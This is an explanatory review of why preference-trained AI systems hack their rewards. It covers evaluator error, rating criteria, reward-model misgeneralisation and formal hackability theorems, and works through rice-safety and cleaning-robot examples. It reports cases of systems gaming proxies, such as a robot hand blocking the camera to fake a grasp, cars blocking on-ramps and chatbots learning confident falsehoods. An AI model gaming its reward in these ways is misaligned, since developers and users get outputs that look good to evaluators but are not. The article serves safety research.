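# Root causes of reward hacking in preference-based training: subjective tasks, limited rating criteria and underqualified evaluators

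## Preference-based training and the three causes proposed for its reward hacking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people recognise good work more easily than they can define it. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers to a question they prefer. Developers collect many such choices, train a second model to predict them, and then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as having become the main way to finetune large language models, the systems behind chatbots, before release.

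The second model's score is a stand-in for what people want. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy reward, the measurable quantity that training increases, and distinguish it from the true reward, which is what the developers actually want. A system hacks its reward when it raises the proxy while the true reward falls or fails to improve. Proxies are common in machine learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking also predates chatbots. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track, and with universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective.

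A model trained on human preferences can be a bad guide to them, for reasons that are not obvious. One common explanation is that the problem lies in the judgements used for training: the task is subjective, the rating criteria miss part of what matters, or the evaluators lack the knowledge, time or access that the judgement requires. How much each of these could explain depends on how training uses the judgements.

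### Three steps from comparisons to a trained chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot already answers questions passably, and a user asks it whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat.

The first step is to collect feedback. The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A, which is correct, says the food is probably not safe, since some bacteria survive cooking and can leave a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B says it is perfectly safe if heated until it steams. An evaluator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, picks the answer they consider better. The developers store the question with the chosen and rejected answers, and many such records make up the preference data.

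The second step turns the records into a reward model, which takes a question and one answer and returns a number. In the set-up that Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues describe in *ODIN* (2024), a paper about chatbots that earn higher scores with longer answers, the reward model starts as a copy of the chatbot with one extra layer on top, which converts the model's internal representation of the text into a single score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

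$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B, given the question $x$. On the right, $r_\theta(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the probability is 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

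Training adjusts $\theta$ so that the predictions fit the recorded choices, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference data, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the records. The loss is large when the model gives the rejected answer the higher score. If the evaluator picked B, the loss falls as B's score rises, whether or not B is true.

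In the third step the chatbot itself changes. It is now the policy: it answers fresh questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y\sim \pi_w(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

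In this expression, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the set of questions, $y$ is an answer, and the policy $\pi_w(\cdot\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities that the chatbot with parameters $w$ assigns to all possible answers. (This $w$ is unrelated to the one in the "winning" answer $y_w$.) $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the chatbot before this step, where SFT means supervised finetuning, an earlier round of training on example answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this change is penalized. Casper and colleagues note that without such a penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense.

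The optimal policy for this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest difference in score greatly changes the relative probabilities of two answers.

When evaluators are to blame for a reward hack, they have given wrong labels, the reward model has learned the error, and the policy has found outputs that score higher because of it. Each of these steps can occur without the next. Some errors cancel out when the reward model averages over many records, and a flawed reward model does no harm if the policy never reaches the outputs that the model scores wrongly. Developers also cannot tell from the training score how far the hacking has progressed. In the typical course that Skalse and colleagues sketch, the true reward first rises along with the proxy, then collapses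 while the proxy keeps rising.

### Where the list of causes comes from

One sentence in the introduction to *ODIN* names all three causes. It says that preference data are often biased and inconsistent, and attributes this to the "difficulty and subjectivity" of what evaluators have to judge, faulty rating criteria, and the limited quality of raters. The sentence has no citation, and the paper does not test the claim. The paper describes the quality of human data as hard to control and focuses on the reward model instead.

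Difficulty and subjectivity are different problems. The rice question is difficult for someone who has never heard of the toxin, but it has a right answer. Whether the answer should run to one line or three paragraphs is subjective, because two well-informed readers can want different things without either being wrong. Difficulty fits better with the cause concerning raters, since how difficult a task is depends on who is judging it. "Quality" is also a poor word for what the raters lack, because how well someone can judge depends on the subject and the working conditions. A food scientist is well qualified to judge the rice answers, less qualified to judge an answer about tax law, and perhaps not qualified at all if she has ninety seconds and no way to look anything up.

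Rating criteria are the written or implied standards that developers ask evaluators to use when choosing between answers. An instruction to pick "the more helpful answer" doesn't specify whether evaluators should prefer a friendly but incorrect answer to a correct but stiff one.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for reward hacking rather than three: human goals lose detail when developers abstract them into scores or rankings, and human feedback is unreliable. The second reason covers both cultural differences among annotators and their lack of expertise, so it combines subjectivity with qualification. This grouping is awkward because the two problems need different remedies. An expert can correct a layman's mistake about bacteria, but not a preference for short answers.

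Earlier research covers parts of the list under other names. Casper and colleagues survey all three problems. Parrish and colleagues (2022) test judges who cannot check an answer, which concerns only evaluators' qualifications. Skalse and colleagues prove results about imperfect rewards and do not study evaluators. Given a true reward and a proxy, they ask whether a change that raises the proxy reward could lower the true one. Their results explain why a small flaw in a reward can matter, but they hold whether the flaw came from subjectivity, criteria, evaluators or something else, so they cannot identify its cause.

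### The causes within a wider survey

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. A short fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy jointly. They also label each problem "tractable" or "fundamental". Developers could deal with a tractable problem by doing RLHF better. Better practice may ease a fundamental problem, but overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. They call the distinction soft and mark several of their own placements as marginal.

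| Proposed cause | Where it falls in the survey | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Task subjectivity | Reward model: one reward function for many different people | Fundamental |
| Limited rating criteria | Feedback: choice of instructions | Tractable |
| Limited rating criteria | Feedback: how much a comparison or rating can express | Fundamental |
| Evaluator qualification | Feedback: lack of time, attention or information | Tractable |
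| Evaluator qualification | Feedback: tasks too hard to judge, and evaluators whom outputs can mislead | Fundamental |

Subjectivity is classed as a problem with the reward model rather than with the feedback because of how data collection is usually modelled, $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$. Here $y_i$ is the feedback, $x_i$ the example being judged, $\mathcal{H}$ a single human and $\epsilon_i$ random noise. Since the formula includes only one person, it treats disagreement between people as noise, and when preferences conflict, the majority's prevail. A single score cannot represent everyone's preferences, even though each label may accurately record what one person wanted.

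In three earlier papers cited by the survey, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. These figures don't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. Two evaluators would agree 68% of the time if they were drawn from a population that splits 80 to 20, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, or if they wanted the same thing but each independently made a mistake on one comparison in five.

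The 2026 position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* ties disagreement directly to reward hacking, arguing that averaging over contradictory signals creates spurious correlations that models then learn to exploit. It adds that an aggregated reward model cannot tell unanimous cases from evenly split ones. That seems too strong under Bradley–Terry, because a unanimous pair pushes the scores far apart and an evenly split pair pulls them together. However, the scores don't distinguish a pair that divides people sharply from one that nobody cares about, since the two responses get equal scores in both cases.

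The survey identifies two problems with the rating criteria. The first is that the choice of instructions for annotators is somewhat arbitrary, and as of 2023 the authors knew of no public research on what difference the wording makes. The second is that a choice between two outputs records which one the evaluator preferred but not by how much. Suppose an evaluator always values one kind of answer at 1. She values a second kind at 10 the 40% of the time she notices its merit, and at 0 otherwise. The second kind averages 4 by her own ratings but loses 60% of comparisons, so a reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly will rank the worse kind first. Richer feedback would help, but it takes more effort per record, and the authors treat that trade-off as unavoidable.

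The problem of underqualified evaluators is partly tractable and partly fundamental. Evaluators who rush can be given more time, and those who see too little can be shown more. In the survey's example of seeing too little, evaluators judged whether a robotic hand had grasped an object by watching flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. Better camera angles might have fixed that. Harder cases remain even when evaluators have plenty of time and information. The survey cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Casper and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models surpass their evaluators.

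### Random and systematic error

How often evaluators err matters much less than whether their errors correlate with some feature of the output.

Go back to the rice question and suppose that 80% of evaluators, judging carefully, prefer the correct answer A. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. A keeps four fifths of its wins and picks up one fifth of its losses:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

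So A still wins 68% of comparisons. In general, if a share $p$ of evaluators prefers A and a share $e$ of labels flips at random, A's lead over an even split shrinks from $p - \tfrac12$ to $(1-2e)(p-\tfrac12)$. The two answers keep their order as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores drops from about 1.39 to 0.75. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer, the ideal policy would favour A by about 1,900 to 1 instead of the roughly million to 1 it would reach with clean labels, a difference no user would notice.

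If the rate of random errors rises to 40%, A still wins 56% of comparisons. Errors that depend on a feature of the answers have a different effect. If B sounds sure of itself, and half of the evaluators who would have chosen A on careful reading choose B for its tone, 40% of all labels are again wrong. But every error now favors B, so A wins only 40% of comparisons. B's score ends up 0.41 points above A's, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy gives B about 58 times as often as A. Real training stops short of the ideal policy but pushes in that direction.

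Systematic error does not always reverse the order within a pair. If tone had swayed only a quarter of A's supporters, A would still have won 60% of the comparisons. But the policy can write answers other than A and B, and if the reward model has learned to reward confidence, a more confident version of any answer scores higher, on any topic. This can happen even if the bias decides only the pairs that are otherwise close.

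Some evidence suggests that reward models pick up this feature. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites work in which reward models favour answers that sound more confident. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists authoritative tone among the cues that consistently triggered approval and that optimisation then exploits. Both papers are surveys reporting others' findings, so they establish that the pattern occurs but not how large it is.

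*RLHF-V* (2023), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, makes a similar distinction between components of preference labels. Fitting one component can lead to reward hacking. Another, the ordinary variation in how people phrase things, does not bias the learning and only means that developers need more labelled data. More data reduces the effect of random error but tends to entrench systematic error, because each further batch of labels reinforces the same mistake in the reward model.

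People who have never heard of the toxin in the rice tend to err in the same direction, towards the answer that sounds right without that knowledge. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that uneven expertise among annotators can introduce noisy data, especially in knowledge-intensive tasks. This is sometimes true, but the word "noise" can mislead when the errors lean the same way.

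Random error also does harm when data are scarce. If answer A wins 68% of comparisons against a worse answer, the worse answer comes out ahead 32% of the time when the data contain only one comparison. With three comparisons the figure is 24%, and with about a hundred it is far below one in a thousand. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) treats such chance results as a separate cause of reward hacking. A poor answer that rarely appears in the data can look good by luck, and the paper shows that DPO and SimPO, two methods that train the policy directly on preference data without a separate reward model, overfit to the lucky result. This can happen even when evaluators are unbiased and qualified. Chance errors average out for common features, such as a confident tone, that appear in thousands of records.

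### Bad reward models from good labels

All three causes are faults in the judgements. A reward model can also go wrong when every label is correct, which Casper and colleagues count among the fundamental problems. Many different scoring rules can fit the same preference data, even with infinite data, and training may produce one that relies on an accidental feature.

Suppose that evaluators always choose the true answer, even when a false one sounds more confident. Suppose also that, before preference training, the chatbot tends to sound confident when it is right and hesitant when it is wrong. The true answers in the preference data will then be mostly the confident ones. A reward model that scores confidence will make nearly the same predictions on these data as one that scores truth, and confidence is much easier to detect. According to the survey, when confidence and correctness go together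 in the original model, the reward model learns to favor confident answers, and the policy then learns to sound confident. The truth-scoring and confidence-scoring models diverge only when the policy starts to produce confident, false answers.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points to earlier findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently from one another on inputs unlike those data. This difference is hard to blame on the evaluators, because the models learned from the same labels. Just before it lists the three causes, *ODIN* notes that reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar outputs and that a capable policy can learn to generate such outputs.

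Wang and colleagues propose a broader competing explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis. People want truth, tact, safety and many other qualities from an answer, but a reward model reduces them all to one number, so some answers of very different quality must get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever of these answers is easiest to produce. Evaluators' mistakes would make this worse, but the hypothesis predicts it even without them. The hypothesis partly overlaps with the limited-criteria explanation, except that the scoring would lose information even if the criteria were complete. It is more a framework for organising known cases than a tested result.

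A chatbot's confident errors are therefore weak evidence that the people who rated it were at fault. The preference data gives better evidence, because it shows whether evaluators chose confident answers over better ones before any training. The cause also affects what developers should do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the two problems separately in its table of preference-data errors. It recommends fact-checking, expert labels and grounding answers in retrieved documents when evaluators prefer fluent wrong answers, and adversarial prompts and further rounds of data collection when the policy has begun producing unusual outputs.

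Fresh labels also have a drawback, because the policy now supplies the answers that evaluators compare. Casper and colleagues warn that overrated features gradually fill the new data while underrated ones disappear from it. If nearly every answer about the rice is confident by then, evaluators rarely get to choose a hedged one.

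## A cleaning robot: what happens when a reward leaves something out

A reward can omit something that matters even when no evaluator has made a mistake. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner writes down a number for each room, without using preference data or a reward model. The example is small enough to check every possible behaviour by hand and see when an omission does damage.

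*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had already used an office-cleaning robot to distinguish two faults in an objective. The objective can ignore part of the environment, so that a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. It can also be open to gaming, so that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. The paper used "reward hacking" only for the second fault, but the later definition covers both. Forgetting to mention a room, as the owner did, is closer to the vase example.

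### Eight ways to clean a house

The robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, the attic, bedroom and kitchen, so it has eight possible policies. The reward for a policy is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose each room is worth 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The owner asks only for the attic and bedroom, which makes the proxy [1, 1, 0]. This proxy gives no credit for cleaning the kitchen, but it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. At worst, it breaks a tie. Under the proxy, cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, though their true rewards are equal.

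If the owner asks only for the attic to be cleaned, the proxy becomes [1, 0, 0]. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen then gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1.

A reward can also include every room but weight them incorrectly. In the other two cases, the owner values the rooms differently but gives the robot the same credit for each.

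| True reward | Proxy reward | Pair of policies in the wrong order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None | Safe |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic (proxy 1, true 1) against bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None | Safe |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) against kitchen (proxy 1, true 3) | Hackable |

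Skalse and colleagues draw an intuitive rule from these cases, which is that the details a reward omits must not together outweigh any detail it keeps. If the kitchen and the attic are each worth 1, a reward that keeps the attic can omit the kitchen, but omitting the bedroom as well breaks the rule because the two rooms together outweigh the attic.

The rule can fail even when the owner follows it. If the true reward for the attic, bedroom and kitchen is [3, 2, 1.5], the rule allows the proxy to leave out the kitchen, which is worth less than either of the other rooms. The proxy then scores the attic alone at 3 and the bedroom and kitchen together at 2, although their true values are 3 and 3.5. When the proxy has the right values for the rooms it keeps, the omitted rooms must not add up to more than the smallest difference between any two of its totals. Here the totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5,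 so the smallest difference is 1, and the kitchen is worth more than that. Skalse and colleagues concede in an appendix that their analysis yields no simple rule for safe omission, and that one has to check that the proxy does not reverse the order of any two sets of rooms.

The smallest difference between two total scores shrinks quickly as a list of criteria grows. There are 1,024 ways to meet or miss ten criteria worth 100 points in total. If none of these combinations tie, at least two must have scores within a tenth of a point of each other, and omitting a criterion worth more than that can reverse their ranking.

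### The definition of a hackable pair

The formal definition replaces rooms with any task in which a system acts step by step. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under reward functions $\mathcal{R}_1$ and $\mathcal{R}_2$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

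$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are unhackable. A tie under one reward and a strict preference under the other does not make them hackable, which is why [1, 1, 0] is unhackable.

Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. The two rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, or one may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The question is whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

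Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation, simplification. A simplified reward must turn at least one strict preference into a tie, without reversing any preference or breaking an existing tie. Crediting every room equally simplifies [1, 1.5, 2], because all eight policies have different true values and the proxy only turns some of those differences into ties. Forgetting the kitchen does not simplify [1, 1, 1], because it breaks the tie between kitchen and attic. No useful simplification of [1, 1, 1] exists. Any reward that keeps the three rooms tied has the form [c, c, c], which preserves every preference if c is positive, makes all policies tie if c is zero, and reverses every strict preference if c is negative.

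### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is safe only because the robot must clean a room fully or not at all. Suppose instead that it can clean each room with some probability. At 50% for all three rooms, its expected true reward is 1.5 and its expected proxy reward is 1. If it raises the probability for the attic to 60% and lowers the kitchen's to 30%, the proxy reward rises to 1.1 while the true reward falls to 1.4, so the proxy becomes hackable once the robot can mix the eight original policies.

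Theorem 1 generalises this. It relies on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{I}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\Big], \qquad J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mathcal{R}(s,a)\,\mathcal{F}^{\pi}(s,a).$$

In the second equation, expected reward is a sum of visit counts weighted by the reward function. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because the equation is linear, policies with equal expected reward under a given reward function lie on a flat surface, just as points of equal height on an evenly sloping field lie on a straight line.

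Suppose a policy has room around it, so that every small change to its action probabilities is also allowed. Two flat surfaces pass through this policy, one of equal true reward and one of equal proxy reward. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and the wedges between them include policies with higher proxy reward but lower true reward. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both rewards rise in the same direction. Because everything is linear, surfaces that coincide here are parallel everywhere else, so the rewards order all policies identically. This gives the theorem that two non-trivial unhackable rewards must be equivalent on any set of policies that contains an open set (a region with such room in every direction).

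The theorem still applies if we exclude the bad policies that a competent training algorithm would not produce. The set of policies within any fixed distance of the best score contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem covers both. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result differently, by comparing the directions in which two values increase. If some small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

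For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Theorem 2 guarantees that any reward has another that is non-trivial, unhackable with it and not equivalent to it. The proof changes the reward continuously towards its opposite, avoiding trivial rewards. A preference between two policies must become a tie before it reverses, and when the first tie appears, the original and changed rewards still don't contradict each other. The same thing happens in the robot example if the owner starts from [1, 1, 1] and gradually lowers the kitchen's reward. The proxy stays unhackable down to [1, 1, 0] and becomes hackable as soon as the kitchen's reward is negative.

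The theorem as first published required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line, as they always do when there are just two policies. The theorem fails in that case because any non-trivial reward ranks one policy above the other, so two such rewards either agree completely or contradict each other.

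The theorems' restriction to finite environments is not much of an obstacle to applying them to a chatbot, since a chatbot picks from a fixed vocabulary and developers can cap the length of an answer. The policy set is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{25}$ possible texts of five tokens, and a policy may assign different probabilities to the next token after each. No network has that many adjustable parameters, so the policies a given network can represent are a tiny subset of all policies and contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues only partly characterise such sets, giving one example that allows an interesting unhackable pair and one that does not. The argument from directions still applies within the subset. Unless the true reward and the proxy increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the network's parameters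 raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A learned reward model is unlikely to match the true reward that closely.

### What the theorems imply about rating criteria

The theorems hold regardless of why the proxy is imperfect. Forgetting the other rooms looks like a case of limited rating criteria, but the same proxy, [1, 0, 0], could also come from evaluators who can't see into those rooms, or from a household that disagrees about which rooms matter and lets one person specify the reward.

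The theorems imply that completing the list of criteria, a common remedy, does not by itself rule out reward hacking. The criteria also need the right weights. A proxy of [1, 1, 1] includes every room but is still hackable when the kitchen is worth 3. If the policy set allows variation in every direction, the proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

A reward is "hackable" if a bad trade exists, even if training never leads the robot to make it. With no time limit, a robot that maximises [1, 1, 1] cleans the whole house, which is also best for an owner who values the rooms at [1, 1.5, 3]. The flaw does harm only under some constraint. If one battery charge covers either the kitchen or the other two rooms, the robot will clean the other two, which are worth 2.5 to the owner, instead of the kitchen, which is worth 3.

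Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a reversal of any size, however rare. It is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours of this kind are still a worry, because a system may learn them early and lead developers to trust the proxy. They proved the results only for finite environments and for rewards that depend on the current state and action. They also write that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, whose 2022 experiments they cite, built proxies for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five.

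Given these limits, one of their conclusions seems too strong. They write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem does imply, at least approximately, that learned rewards are hackable, but it doesn't follow that optimising them is unsafe. Limited optimisation of a hackable proxy can improve the true reward, and they note that developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care. Their practical advice is more moderate. They suggest using the learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

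An earlier result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), which they also discuss, is more directly about missing criteria. When a proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, optimising it can push the true reward arbitrarily low. The result relies on economic assumptions that the robot example lacks: each further unit of a feature must add less value and require giving up more of the others.

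### Correlation instead of perfect order

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that no realistic proxy can satisfy a definition that requires it to match the true reward's ordering. They base their own definition on how designers choose proxies. A traffic controller's designer might pick average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speed goes with shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* therefore calls a reward a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as ordinary driving. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

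A proxy can be hackable by one definition and not by the other. Suppose that the robot replaces a cleaner who cleaned each room on half of all days, independently. With a true reward of [1, 1, 1], the proxy [1, 0, 0] has a correlation of 0.58 and [1, 1, 0] has 0.82. The equal-credit proxy has a higher correlation, 0.91, with a true reward of [1, 1.5, 3]. It is still hackable by the older definition, but not by the newer one, because a robot that maximises it cleans every room. The attic-only proxy is hackable by both. A robot can maximise it by cleaning one room, whereas the old cleaner averaged one and a half.

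The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Let $D$ be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}.$$

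The gain in proxy reward counts in favour of the new policy, and its divergence from the base policy counts against it. The new policy is not allowed to do anything that the base policy never did.

In the robot example with the attic-only proxy, a robot that always cleans the attic and treats the other rooms as the old cleaner did has a divergence of 1. The formula guarantees that its true reward rises by at least 0.28, and the actual gain is 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic gets the same proxy reward, but its divergence is 7, so the formula no longer guarantees a gain, and its true reward falls by 0.5.

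This fits language models better than a demand for perfect order. The chatbot before reinforcement learning is a natural base policy, and RLHF already penalises departures from it, though it measures them with the KL divergence rather than the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too small for outputs that were very rare before reinforcement learning. If an answer becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL term for it grows with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while the chi-squared term grows with 1,000.

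They tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is small compared with the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs. The test also can't detect errors that the two reward models share, because those count as true reward. If both had learned to favour confident answers, for example, a chatbot would have scored higher just for sounding more confident.

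Two assumptions are harder to meet. The first is that developers know $r$, but they cannot calculate it without knowing the true reward, so they cannot use the formula to choose the right strength of penalty. The second is that the correlation is positive, which depends on the evaluators. In the rice example, a confident tone misled half of the careful majority, and the reward model ranked the wrong answer first. On that question alone the correlation is −1, so the guarantee does not apply.

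For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, it doesn't matter whether the penalty applies to its choice of answer or to the situations it ends up in. But when an agent takes many steps, small changes in its actions can add up to a large change in its situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses kept the controller's actions close to the base policy's but let the patient's glucose move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the same problem in language models trained over long conversations or with tools.

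*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition but changes the training. The earlier method optimises against one fixed proxy, while the new one searches for the policy that performs best under the worst reward consistent with a correlation of $r$. The new method had better worst-case results in experiments, but it still needs a value for $r$.

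### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

An owner who has left something out can also watch what the robot does and correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates this. The method trains a policy on a handwritten proxy reward. An evaluator then compares that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an older system. The method fits a correction to the evaluator's preferences, adds it to the proxy and repeats.

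Many corrections would explain the same preferences, so the method favours small ones. It discourages changes where the original proxy already matched the evaluator's preferences. Where the two differed, it favours lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour over raising the reward for the preferred one. This suits a proxy that leaves out a drawback. In one of the four test simulations, the handwritten reward for managing a pandemic left out the political drawbacks of lockdowns, and the policy kept strict lockdowns when infections were low. The method is less suited to the proxy that left out the kitchen. If the evaluator prefers a clean bedroom and kitchen to a clean attic, the method first tends to cut the attic's reward, which gives the robot no reason to clean the other rooms. The preference for cuts fades over successive rounds, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the method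 also did well with proxies that underrated some behaviour, such as a handwritten reward for insulin dosing that penalised the healthiest treatment because it cost more.

Across the four simulations (pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and a small grid world), the method matched or beat every alternative for a given number of comparisons. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error. The experiments show that good comparisons can fill gaps in written criteria, but they don't test evaluators who use the wrong criteria, can't judge whole episodes of behaviour or disagree about what they want.

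The theoretical guarantee is even narrower, because it assumes noiseless preferences and comparisons of every pair of behaviours that the two policies produce. Under these and some further conditions, once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable in the older sense, but only relative to a set containing those two policies. The guarantee doesn't rule out hacking that involves other policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test language models, and their method is for settings where no good reference policy exists, whereas a chatbot's developers usually have one.

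### Limited effort and unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, return to the missing criterion and argue that no amount of repair will remove the problem. They adapt an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom from 1991, in which employees neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. The argument rests on four axioms: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the AI system responds to evaluation, and its effort is limited. They also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities with diminishing returns to effort. Its weight on quality $i$ is

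$$v_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i + \lambda\,r_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the true value of the quality, and $r_i$ is the reward the evaluation gives for it, which is zero if the evaluation doesn't cover it. ($r_i$ is not the correlation $r$ above.) The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' actual goal, drives the system.

If the robot has nine hours, all three rooms are worth 1, and a room's cleanliness is the square root of the hours spent on it, the best plan is three hours per room. If the evaluation covers only the attic and the bedroom, with a reward of 1 for each, and $\lambda$ is one half, the weights become 1, 1 and 0.5. The robot then spends four hours on each of the evaluated rooms and one on the kitchen. The same omission was safe when the robot could clean every room fully or not at all, but with limited time it leads the robot to neglect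 the kitchen.

The harm from this neglect depends on numbers that the axioms don't fix. In this example, total cleanliness falls from 5.20 to 5, a loss of about 4%. If the robot's behavior depends almost completely on the evaluation, it abandons the kitchen and the loss approaches 18%. Both losses are measured against the best possible plan, not against the robot's behavior before training. A system could therefore improve on every quality during training and still count as reward hacking in Wang and Huang's sense, because it could have divided its effort better. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking.

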